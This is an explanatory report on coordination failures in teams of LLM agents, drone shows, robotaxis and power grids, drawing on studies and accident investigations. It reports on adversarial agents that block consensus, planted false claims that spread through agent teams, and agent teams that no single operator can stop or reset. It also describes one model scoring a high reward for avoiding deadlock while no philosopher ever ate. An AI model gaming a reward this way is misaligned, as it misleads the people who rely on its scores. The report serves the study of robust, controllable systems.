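In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents to agree on a number. Each agent started with a number, and the group had 50 rounds to settle on one of those starting numbers. Every message arrived, and no agent had a reason to prefer one number to another. A short program could solve this in one round by always choosing the smallest number. In 600 runs with no faulty agents, the groups reached a valid agreement only 41.6% of the time.

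Most of the failures were liveness failures, in which the agents ran out of time. They rarely settled on a wrong value. Larger groups did worse. Both models were small versions of Qwen3, and the one with 14 billion parameters succeeded about four times as often as the one with 8 billion. When the instructions mentioned that faulty agents might be present, the larger model's success rate fell from 75.4% to 59.1%, even though no agents were faulty.

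GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, did well on a harder problem. Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026), in *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, had 36 agents choose between red and blue. Half would earn more if everyone chose red and half if everyone chose blue, but none earned anything unless all 36 chose the same colour. Agents could see only their neighbours' choices. Across six open models, the agents agreed in 165 of 2,160 games (8%), compared with 129 of 180 (72%) for GPT-5.6 Sol.

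The conditions weren't identical, but GPT-5.6 Sol could never message the whole network, the option that helped some of the open models most. Its failures depended heavily on how the agents were connected. Even this better model failed all 30 games in which the agents formed nine tight groups of four and couldn't exchange messages. It succeeded in 86% of the others.

In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) added faulty agents, instructed to prevent agreement, to groups of language-model agents. In theory, 15 working agents can agree despite up to seven faulty ones. With only two faulty ones, 15 copies of a small Llama model agreed in 0% to 80% of runs, depending on how random the model's output was. When ordinary code removed the highest and lowest proposals before each agent saw them, the agents agreed in every run. In another test, without faulty agents, this filter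 raised the success rate from 60% to 100%.

These results come from sets of only ten runs, and the faulty agents always pushed towards extreme numbers, which are the easiest to filter out. Still, they support using a fixed program to reach agreement where possible and the language model for the parts that need judgement.

In both experiments with faulty agents, each agent sent the same message to every agent it could reach, so neither experiment tested what happens when an agent sends different messages to different agents. A single sentence might have the same effect by accident if two agents interpreted it differently, as the Space Shuttle's computers did with the same weak signal. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

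### How a false claim spreads

A confident but wrong message is easier to handle than a Byzantine fault in one respect, because every agent may receive the same mistake. But the receivers can't recognise the mistake from the message alone, according to *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026). Voting doesn't help if most of the team has already accepted it.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, describe the spread of a false claim much like an epidemic. In each round, every agent that holds the claim passes it on to each of its listeners with probability β. An agent that holds it gives it up with probability δ. If every agent hears *k* others, the claim tends to spread at first when

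β*k* > δ.

The researchers planted false claims in simulated work and estimated β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025 for teams without a central agent. If four agents all hear one another, *k* is 3 and β*k* is 1.11, more than 40 times δ. A claim that starts with one agent would reach about one more in the first round. In teams with a central agent, the best estimate of δ was zero, so agents almost never gave up the claim. They also built a program that tracks claims and intervenes. In at least 89% of runs, it kept the false claim from taking hold.

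Tests of individual agents can help predict how errors spread through a team. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, measured how errors in each agent's input changed its output, then combined the results along the paths that messages take. Their predictions of how strongly whole teams would react correlated at 0.84 with the measured reactions, compared with 0.47 for a method that ignored these paths. Giving extra evidence to the agent the method identified as weakest raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points. The experiments used three Qwen models and fixed patterns of communication, so the method may predict less well when agents choose whom to contact.

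Copies of one model also share its weights, the numbers learned in training, so they could all fail for the same reason, as could the four rovers that use one neural network. Using models from different companies might not prevent this. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026), three models received the same histories from a game about agreeing on a name. Claude Haiku 4.5 made the same choice as Gemini 2.0 Flash in 95.4% of 240 cases, and GPT-4o mini matched Gemini in 94.2%. Random choices would match in about 10%.

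This is only indirect evidence, because the histories may have made one choice obviously sensible. A better test, which none of these studies included, would be to give the same misleading input to teams of identical models and teams of mixed models, then compare how often all members make the same mistake.

### Five agents and five forks

In the *dining philosophers* problem, five philosophers sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat. If they all pick up their left fork at once, they deadlock like the four rovers at a crossing.

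*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) gave the problem to five copies of the same model, which acted at the same time and couldn't exchange messages. Deadlock rates, which included runs that went over time, ranged from 25% for GPT-5.2 to 90% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Agents that acted at random deadlocked in only 13% of runs. Identical agents tend to make the same choice, like the two dodging rovers, so a capable model can do worse than chance.

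Flexible reasoning resolved the deadlock, but only when the agents could exchange enough messages. With one round of messages before each move, Gemini 2.5 Flash still deadlocked in 87% of runs, but with three rounds it didn't deadlock in any of 20 runs. A fixed rule about which fork to pick up first worked just as well and needed no messages, so the experiment doesn't show that language models can resolve deadlocks that fixed rules can't. Language models might be more useful where the designers had no suitable rule, for example if a broken rover blocked the only track, but the experiment didn't test that.

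A team of agents can avoid deadlock and still get nothing done. In *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (2026), a follow-up by Hasan and BusiReddyGari, the scoring gave a bonus for avoiding deadlock, so Mistral-Small 24B earned a high average reward of 0.827 even though no philosopher ever ate.

### When words leave too much open

Fixed message formats rule out some misunderstandings. If satellites exchange plans in a form with a required field for the start time, the receiver can reject a plan that lacks one. In ordinary language, an agent can leave out something important and still write a convincing message. Agents studied by Shekkizhar and colleagues reported documents as "not provided" when they had never asked the agent that held them. A reader can't tell from that phrase whether the document is missing or nobody asked for it.

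*The Collaboration Tax* (2026) lists similar problems in failed collaborations on puzzles. Agents gave incomplete descriptions in 78 cases, stated wrong counts without confirming them in 64, and moved without confirming the layout in 109. Four experts assessed whether agents had established the facts they shared, and agreed only moderately, with a kappa of about 0.4. There is no comparison with agents that used a fixed format, so the counts don't show how many of these failures such a format would prevent. Fixed formats can't prevent every mix-up, as ROMEO's confusion of two reference frames shows.

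### Repairing a broken hand-off

Many teams work in sequence, so that one agent's result becomes the next agent's input. A hand-off fails if the first agent leaves out a necessary fact, sends it to the wrong agent, or sends it correctly and the receiver doesn't use it. BRIDGE, the system by Su and colleagues, looks for such gaps while the team is working:

1. It keeps a map of which agent needs which fact, who should supply it, and whether it has arrived.
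2. If it finds a gap, it considers a few possible repairs, such as asking the sender for the fact or adding it to the message.
3. It makes a repair only if similar ones helped in earlier tests and did harm in at most 5% of cases.
4. It checks that the repair has closed the gap. If not, it sends the original message.

In the earlier tests, the researchers introduced faults into recorded runs and continued each run with and without a repair. The table shows how often teams then completed new tasks on two benchmarks.

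| Benchmark | Model | Without BRIDGE | With BRIDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SILO-BENCH | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 63.3% | 75.6% |
| SILO-BENCH | GPT-5.6 Terra | 68.9% | 77.8% |
| TeamBench | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 48.9% | 60.0% |
| TeamBench | GPT-5.6 Terra | 46.7% | 52.2% |

Repairing every gap seems to be worse than repairing none. When BRIDGE repaired every gap it could on SILO-BENCH, the success rate with DeepSeek fell to 56.7%, and it fell equally when BRIDGE skipped the final check. Neither drop is quite statistically significant. But agents often managed without the missing fact, and 87.5% of the repairs that BRIDGE would have rejected did not change the outcome. Automatic health checks at Amazon and votes on the Space Shuttle likewise did harm by acting on members that were working.

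BRIDGE can find a gap only if it shows up in the team's messages or tool records, and its estimates of which repairs help must be redone for each model. On 562 traces from the MAST collection, its diagnosis scored only 69.8% on a measure that combines missed failures and false alarms, compared with 67.5% for simply asking the same model. BRIDGE also can't undo a payment, though it can withdraw a message that it hasn't sent yet.

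### Teams that nobody can stop as a whole

BRIDGE also has to see the messages between agents, which is much easier when one organisation runs them all. The framework by Reid and colleagues, prepared for the Australian government, distinguishes three situations by how much control people share over the agents:

- One organisation runs every agent and has direct control over the whole team.
- Several organisations run agents in a shared environment under agreed rules, but each controls only its own.
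- Agents operate on public infrastructure with no central authority.

The framework covers miscoordination, the spread of errors from agent to agent, and who could act against each failure. It is an analysis of existing research and doesn't measure how often these failures happen.

The difference between the first two situations determines whether a reset can work. Suppose the agents of three companies share a list of prices, and a wrong price spreads to all of them. If one company wipes its agents' memories and restarts them, they can pick up the wrong price again from the other two companies' agents. In Amazon's 2008 storage outage, by contrast, one company's engineers could stop every server.

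## Which lessons carry over to drones, road vehicles and power grids?

When several companies' agents share one wrong price, no single company can reset them all. Drone fleets, driverless taxis and power grids raise the same question of who can stop the whole system, although people can usually reach the machines. Experience from spacecraft applies to them only in part, depending mainly on five conditions:

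1. **How soon help can arrive.** Rules for recovering alone matter most where help is slow or uncertain.
2. **How fast harm develops.** Engineers five minutes away can't stop a failure that takes one minute.
3. **Whether a safe resting state exists.** A spacecraft in safe mode can usually wait for days, and it is rarely in anyone's way.
4. **How alike the members are.** Identical machines share weaknesses, so one cause can disable many of them.
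5. **Who controls them.** A single operator can change every machine's rules. Many separate owners need a common standard and somebody to enforce it.

| | Satellites in formation | Drones in a light show | Driverless taxis | Power grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help arrives | After minutes, days or never | Within seconds, from the pilots | Usually promptly, by radio | Within minutes, from control rooms |
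| Harm develops | Often over hours or days | Within seconds | Within minutes | Within seconds |
| Safe resting state | Often, on a well-chosen orbit | On the ground, if nobody is underneath | Parked, but not in a traffic lane | Switched off, which is safe for the equipment only |
| Members | Nearly identical | Nearly identical | Nearly identical | Mixed, but many with similar settings |
| Control | Usually one operator | One operator | One company per fleet | Many owners under common rules |

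Even when operators can see a machine, it is out of reach in practice if harm develops faster than they can act.

### Drones that land when in doubt

A satellite stays in orbit when its control system stops, but a drone that loses power 100 metres up hits the ground in about four and a half seconds. A working drone can hover, but small ones rarely have enough battery power to fly for more than an hour. Operators therefore give drones a *failsafe*, which responds to trouble automatically, for example by flying the drone home or landing it.

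Light shows provide a public record of what happens when many drones fly together. Show drones normally follow paths computed in advance, so they have less freedom than Starling's satellites did. Their paths still have to fit together, and a drone in the wrong place can hit its neighbours.

On 25 May 2026, part of a fleet of 1,000 drones came down during a show over Sydney's Darling Harbour. Cove's *Vivid Sydney drone shows cancelled after Cockle Bay crash* reports that 89 drones were lost, six of which landed on boardwalks and a bridge. Nobody was hurt. The operator, Skymagic, said the radio environment changed after take-off and the drones no longer knew their positions accurately enough, which triggered their failsafes (DroneXL, 2026). Skymagic said the interference was not deliberate. The pilots stopped the show, held the other drones in place and brought them back, according to Boing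 Boing's *Vivid Sydney’s drone show became a drone rainstorm*. Skymagic's explanation is provisional, because Australia's transport accident investigator, the ATSB, did not expect to finish its inquiry until the last quarter of 2026.

Landing is sensible for a single drone that doesn't know where it is, because it limits how far the drone can stray. It is riskier in a fleet. Drones that all descend at the same speed keep their spacing, but if one in eleven descends while the others hover, it may hit a drone below it. Giacomossi and colleagues' design for drone swarms avoids this by giving each drone its own altitude for the flight home. With 1,000 drones spaced 2 metres apart vertically, the stack would be about 2 kilometres high.

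The landing area also has to be clear. The organisers in Sydney kept spectators back from the water, but a witness quoted in Australian Aviation's *Earth-Bound* said a drone fell within metres of people.

An earlier and much larger accident happened in Melbourne in 2023, when 427 drones fell into the Yarra River, according to Australian Aviation. The ATSB's final report (2025) found that the drones could not hold their positions in the strong wind. Some collided or left the permitted area, and failsafes sent most of them down to the water. The pilot didn't know that the control software could display the wind speed affecting the drones. Spare drones would not have helped, because the wind would have hit them too.

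At a drone show in Orlando in December 2024, the operators used a reset and still had an accident. Five of the 500 drones did not accept their launch data, so the staff worked on the Wi-Fi and carried out a "soft reboot" before take-off. During the show several drones collided, and one hit a child in the face and chest, causing serious injuries, according to the *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* from the NTSB, the US accident investigator. FOX 35 Orlando reported the cause under the headline *Missing flight path file led to loss of control*.

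The rule that satellites should agree on a manoeuvre before any of them fires a thruster applies to drones almost unchanged. It is easier to follow before takeoff, because a drone that lacks the right file can stay on the ground.

### Robotaxis at dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. The cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from a remote worker and waits for the answer before going.

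According to Waymo's account to California's regulator (2026), the cars managed well for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level, replies slowed, and some cars stood still at junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes the confirmation rule as a precaution introduced in the company's early days. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so the rule evidently didn't stop them from getting through most junctions.

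Such a rule can work well and then fail quickly. In an invented example, 800 cars each reach a dark junction every ten minutes, and the remote staff can answer ten requests a minute. If the cars ask for help at 10% of junctions, they send eight requests a minute and the staff keep up. If they ask at 15%, they send 12 a minute and a queue forms. The queue grows until so many cars are waiting that the rest send only ten requests a minute. At that point, about 133 cars are waiting, each for about 13 minutes.

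When traffic lights fail and self-driving cars stop to ask for help, each car is acting cautiously, but together they block the streets. This would not be a metastable failure, meaning one that persists after its trigger is gone, because the queue of requests would clear once the lights came back. It would be one if the stopped cars held up others that then asked for help too.

Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others. To clear such a jam, staff may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats every car as independent. If staff answer requests in order of arrival, they may tell a car to go while the car in front is still waiting for an answer.

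*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of the reports mentioned more than one car. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another delayed a public transport vehicle by 41. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent most of that time on hold, and one call lasted 53 minutes. The power cut therefore overloaded both the channel the cars used to get help and the hotline for people trying to move them.

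It is hard to say how much of the disruption Waymo caused. Its cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area, but the company says some had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. In over 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases, according to the county's transportation authority, SFCTA. The city's transportation agency, SFMTA, said the city had no data on where the stops happened or how long they lasted, and that its own records missed many incidents because staff were busy with the emergency.

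Suspending the service did not clear the roads either. Most of the reports to the city came between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension. An operator can stop a whole fleet from taking passengers within minutes, but the cars still have to drive somewhere.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests from cars about dark traffic signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there need to ask less often. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* announced rules that require companies to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds and allow local officials to send electronic orders to clear an area of driverless cars.

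Waymo reduced its robotaxi fleet before a storm in November 2026 and paused the service at around 11 a.m., but one of its cars still blocked a flooded junction, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Having fewer cars on the road probably limited the harm, though a single storm isn't enough to confirm that.

### Generators that protected themselves

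On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power within about 90 seconds. A panel of 49 experts investigated the blackout for ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators.

The collapse involved *reactive power*, energy that flows back and forth in an alternating-current network without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and equipment that supplies it raises the voltage. Long lines that carry little current supply it, so voltage tends to rise on a lightly loaded network. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* give this sequence:

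1. Between 12:03 and 12:22, the power flows oscillated twice. Operators in Spain and France reduced exports and connected more lines. This damped the oscillations but raised the voltage.
2. From 12:32, the voltage rose again. Some large solar and wind plants reduced their output and absorbed less reactive power as a result. Small rooftop systems also switched themselves off.
3. At 12:32:57, a transformer near Granada disconnected because of high voltage, which removed 355 megawatts of generation.
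4. At 12:33:16, plants near Badajoz disconnected, with another 727 megawatts.
5. Within the next two seconds, plants in several provinces disconnected, with another 928 megawatts.
6. By 12:33:19, Spain and Portugal were falling out of step with the rest of Europe. The last link to France failed five seconds later.

Generators disconnect at high voltage to prevent damage to their equipment. But each one that did so also stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage for the rest, so more of them reached their own limits and disconnected. This differs from the loss of a satellite, where the remaining satellites may fail because they take over its work.

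Several settings made this worse. Many renewable plants had to keep their reactive power at a fixed ratio to their output. For example, a solar farm that produced 100 megawatts and absorbed 20 megavars (the unit of reactive power) would absorb only 10 when its output halved, however high the voltage was. Spain also allowed its 400-kilovolt network to reach 435 kilovolts, while generators only had to stay connected up to 435 or 440. Some plants disconnected below the required voltage, or disconnected instantly instead of waiting for a brief peak to pass.

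The first major disconnection shows how local these decisions were. According to ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), the main network near Granada was at 417.9 kilovolts, well below the Spanish limit. Either the voltage was higher on the generators' side of the transformer, or the transformer's protection was too sensitive.

The operators had *shunt reactors*, coils that absorb reactive power, which could have helped. But staff in Spain had to connect them by hand, and only about 58% of their capacity was in use at 12:32. There was no time to connect the rest, so for those seconds the fully staffed control rooms could not help the grid, just as ground controllers cannot help a satellite that is out of radio contact behind the Moon.

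The automatic defences worked as designed but failed because engineers had designed them mainly for a shortage of power. They disconnect consumers to balance supply and demand, but this does not lower the voltage and can raise it.

### How the grid restarted

Most power stations need electricity to start. A few can do a *black start*, which means starting from their own batteries or small generators and then supplying an "island" of network around them. Portugal began restoring power with two such plants. Spain first drew power from France and Morocco, then added its own black starts. Power Peak Digest reports that eight islands were running in Spain by 15:30.

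Black starts failed in several regions, including Galicia and Andalusia, so neighbouring areas had to supply those regions with power. Some voice communications also broke down. Portugal's transmission network was complete again at 12:22 a.m., and Spain's at about 4 a.m. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, had restored 99.95% of demand by 7 a.m.

This was possible because a healthy neighbour could supply power, there was time for repeated attempts, and a large staff could change the plan when a restart failed. A spacecraft team cannot count on any of these. On Proba-3, the Occulter had no way to power the Coronagraph. A disabled spacecraft, unlike a stopped generator, can also drift away or run into another one before it is restarted.

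### Are these systems too different to compare?

A grid follows the laws of electricity, a show drone follows a script, and a robotaxi can ask a person for help. Because of these differences, the comparison might yield only general advice such as "prevent cascades", which doesn't tell an engineer what to change. The three cases are a rough test of whether the five conditions would have revealed the weak point, and whether spacecraft practice would have supplied a remedy.

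For drones, the conditions show the importance of considering causes of failure that drones share and what is beneath the fleet, both of which mattered in Sydney and Melbourne. The failure in Orlando could also be addressed by following spacecraft practice and confirming that every drone has the right plan before any of them moves.

Copying spacecraft practice would have been a mistake for driverless cars. A satellite in safe mode roughly stops and waits for people, and the cars blocked the junctions by doing the same. The conditions for safe mode aren't met on the road, because a traffic lane isn't a safe place to stop and help is slow when hundreds of cars need it at once.

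On the grid, harm developed faster than people could act, and a unit that switched off protected only itself. The remedies all come from electrical engineering and include plants that adjust their reactive power to the voltage and shunt reactors that switch on automatically.

The sceptic is largely right about remedies, but less so about finding weak points. The evidence that the five conditions help find weak points is still limited, because it is easy to choose conditions that fit past accidents. A stronger test would be to apply the conditions to several fleets now, write down the expected weak points, and compare those predictions with later incidents.

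### What each field could borrow

Some methods used in spaceflight have already spread to other fields. *Failure mode and effects analysis* lists the ways each part can fail and the consequences. The US military developed it, NASA used it for the Apollo programme, and Ford later brought it into car design. Because it mostly covers one part at a time, it would probably not have revealed the danger of hundreds of working cars requesting help at once. Failsafe landings and cars that stop when unsure resemble safe mode, but that doesn't show that the idea came from spacecraft. Runtime monitors for drones, such as the one Giacomossi and colleagues propose, also closely resemble those in other safety-critical fields.

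Other practices don't fit drones and cars, which have nothing like an orbit to keep them apart for days without control. Satellite operators can publish a manoeuvre 24 hours ahead, but two cars at a junction have only seconds to coordinate. Rules for shrinking a team after each permanent loss matter less where a tow truck can collect a failed vehicle.

Space engineers could learn at least as much in return, starting with the need to treat help from the ground as a limited resource. If a solar storm puts 100 satellites into safe mode and each needs two hours of an operator's time, five operators working without a break would take 40 hours to recover them. Operators could use an alert like Waymo's, which responds to the number of requests across the fleet rather than to any single request.

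The second lesson is to coordinate the thresholds at which team members enter protective modes. If all four satellites around the Moon enter safe mode at the same battery level and stop relaying messages, a shared power shortage will leave the team with no relays. An intermediate mode could switch off the cameras first and keep the radios on. Designers would have to check that this doesn't drain the batteries of satellites that need to shut down.

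The third lesson is to practise restarting. ENTSO-E's panel recommends realistic black-start tests and joint training at least every three years, and voice communications that keep working for 24 hours without the public network. The training should include reconnecting parts of the grid that have been running separately. A satellite team could practise the equivalent in a reachable orbit by splitting into two groups that plan separately and then rejoin.

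The blackout panel also said that grid operators should investigate unexpected disconnections on ordinary days, because these can reveal faulty settings before a major failure. Space agencies could likewise investigate small lapses in coordination and publish the results. The panel's leaders came from grid operators in Austria and Hungary, which the blackout had not affected, and its report runs to 472 pages. By contrast, ESA's mission manager did not identify the operation that triggered the loss of Proba-3's Coronagraph. Engineers designing another formation would need to know which operation it was to check whether theirs could fail in the same way.
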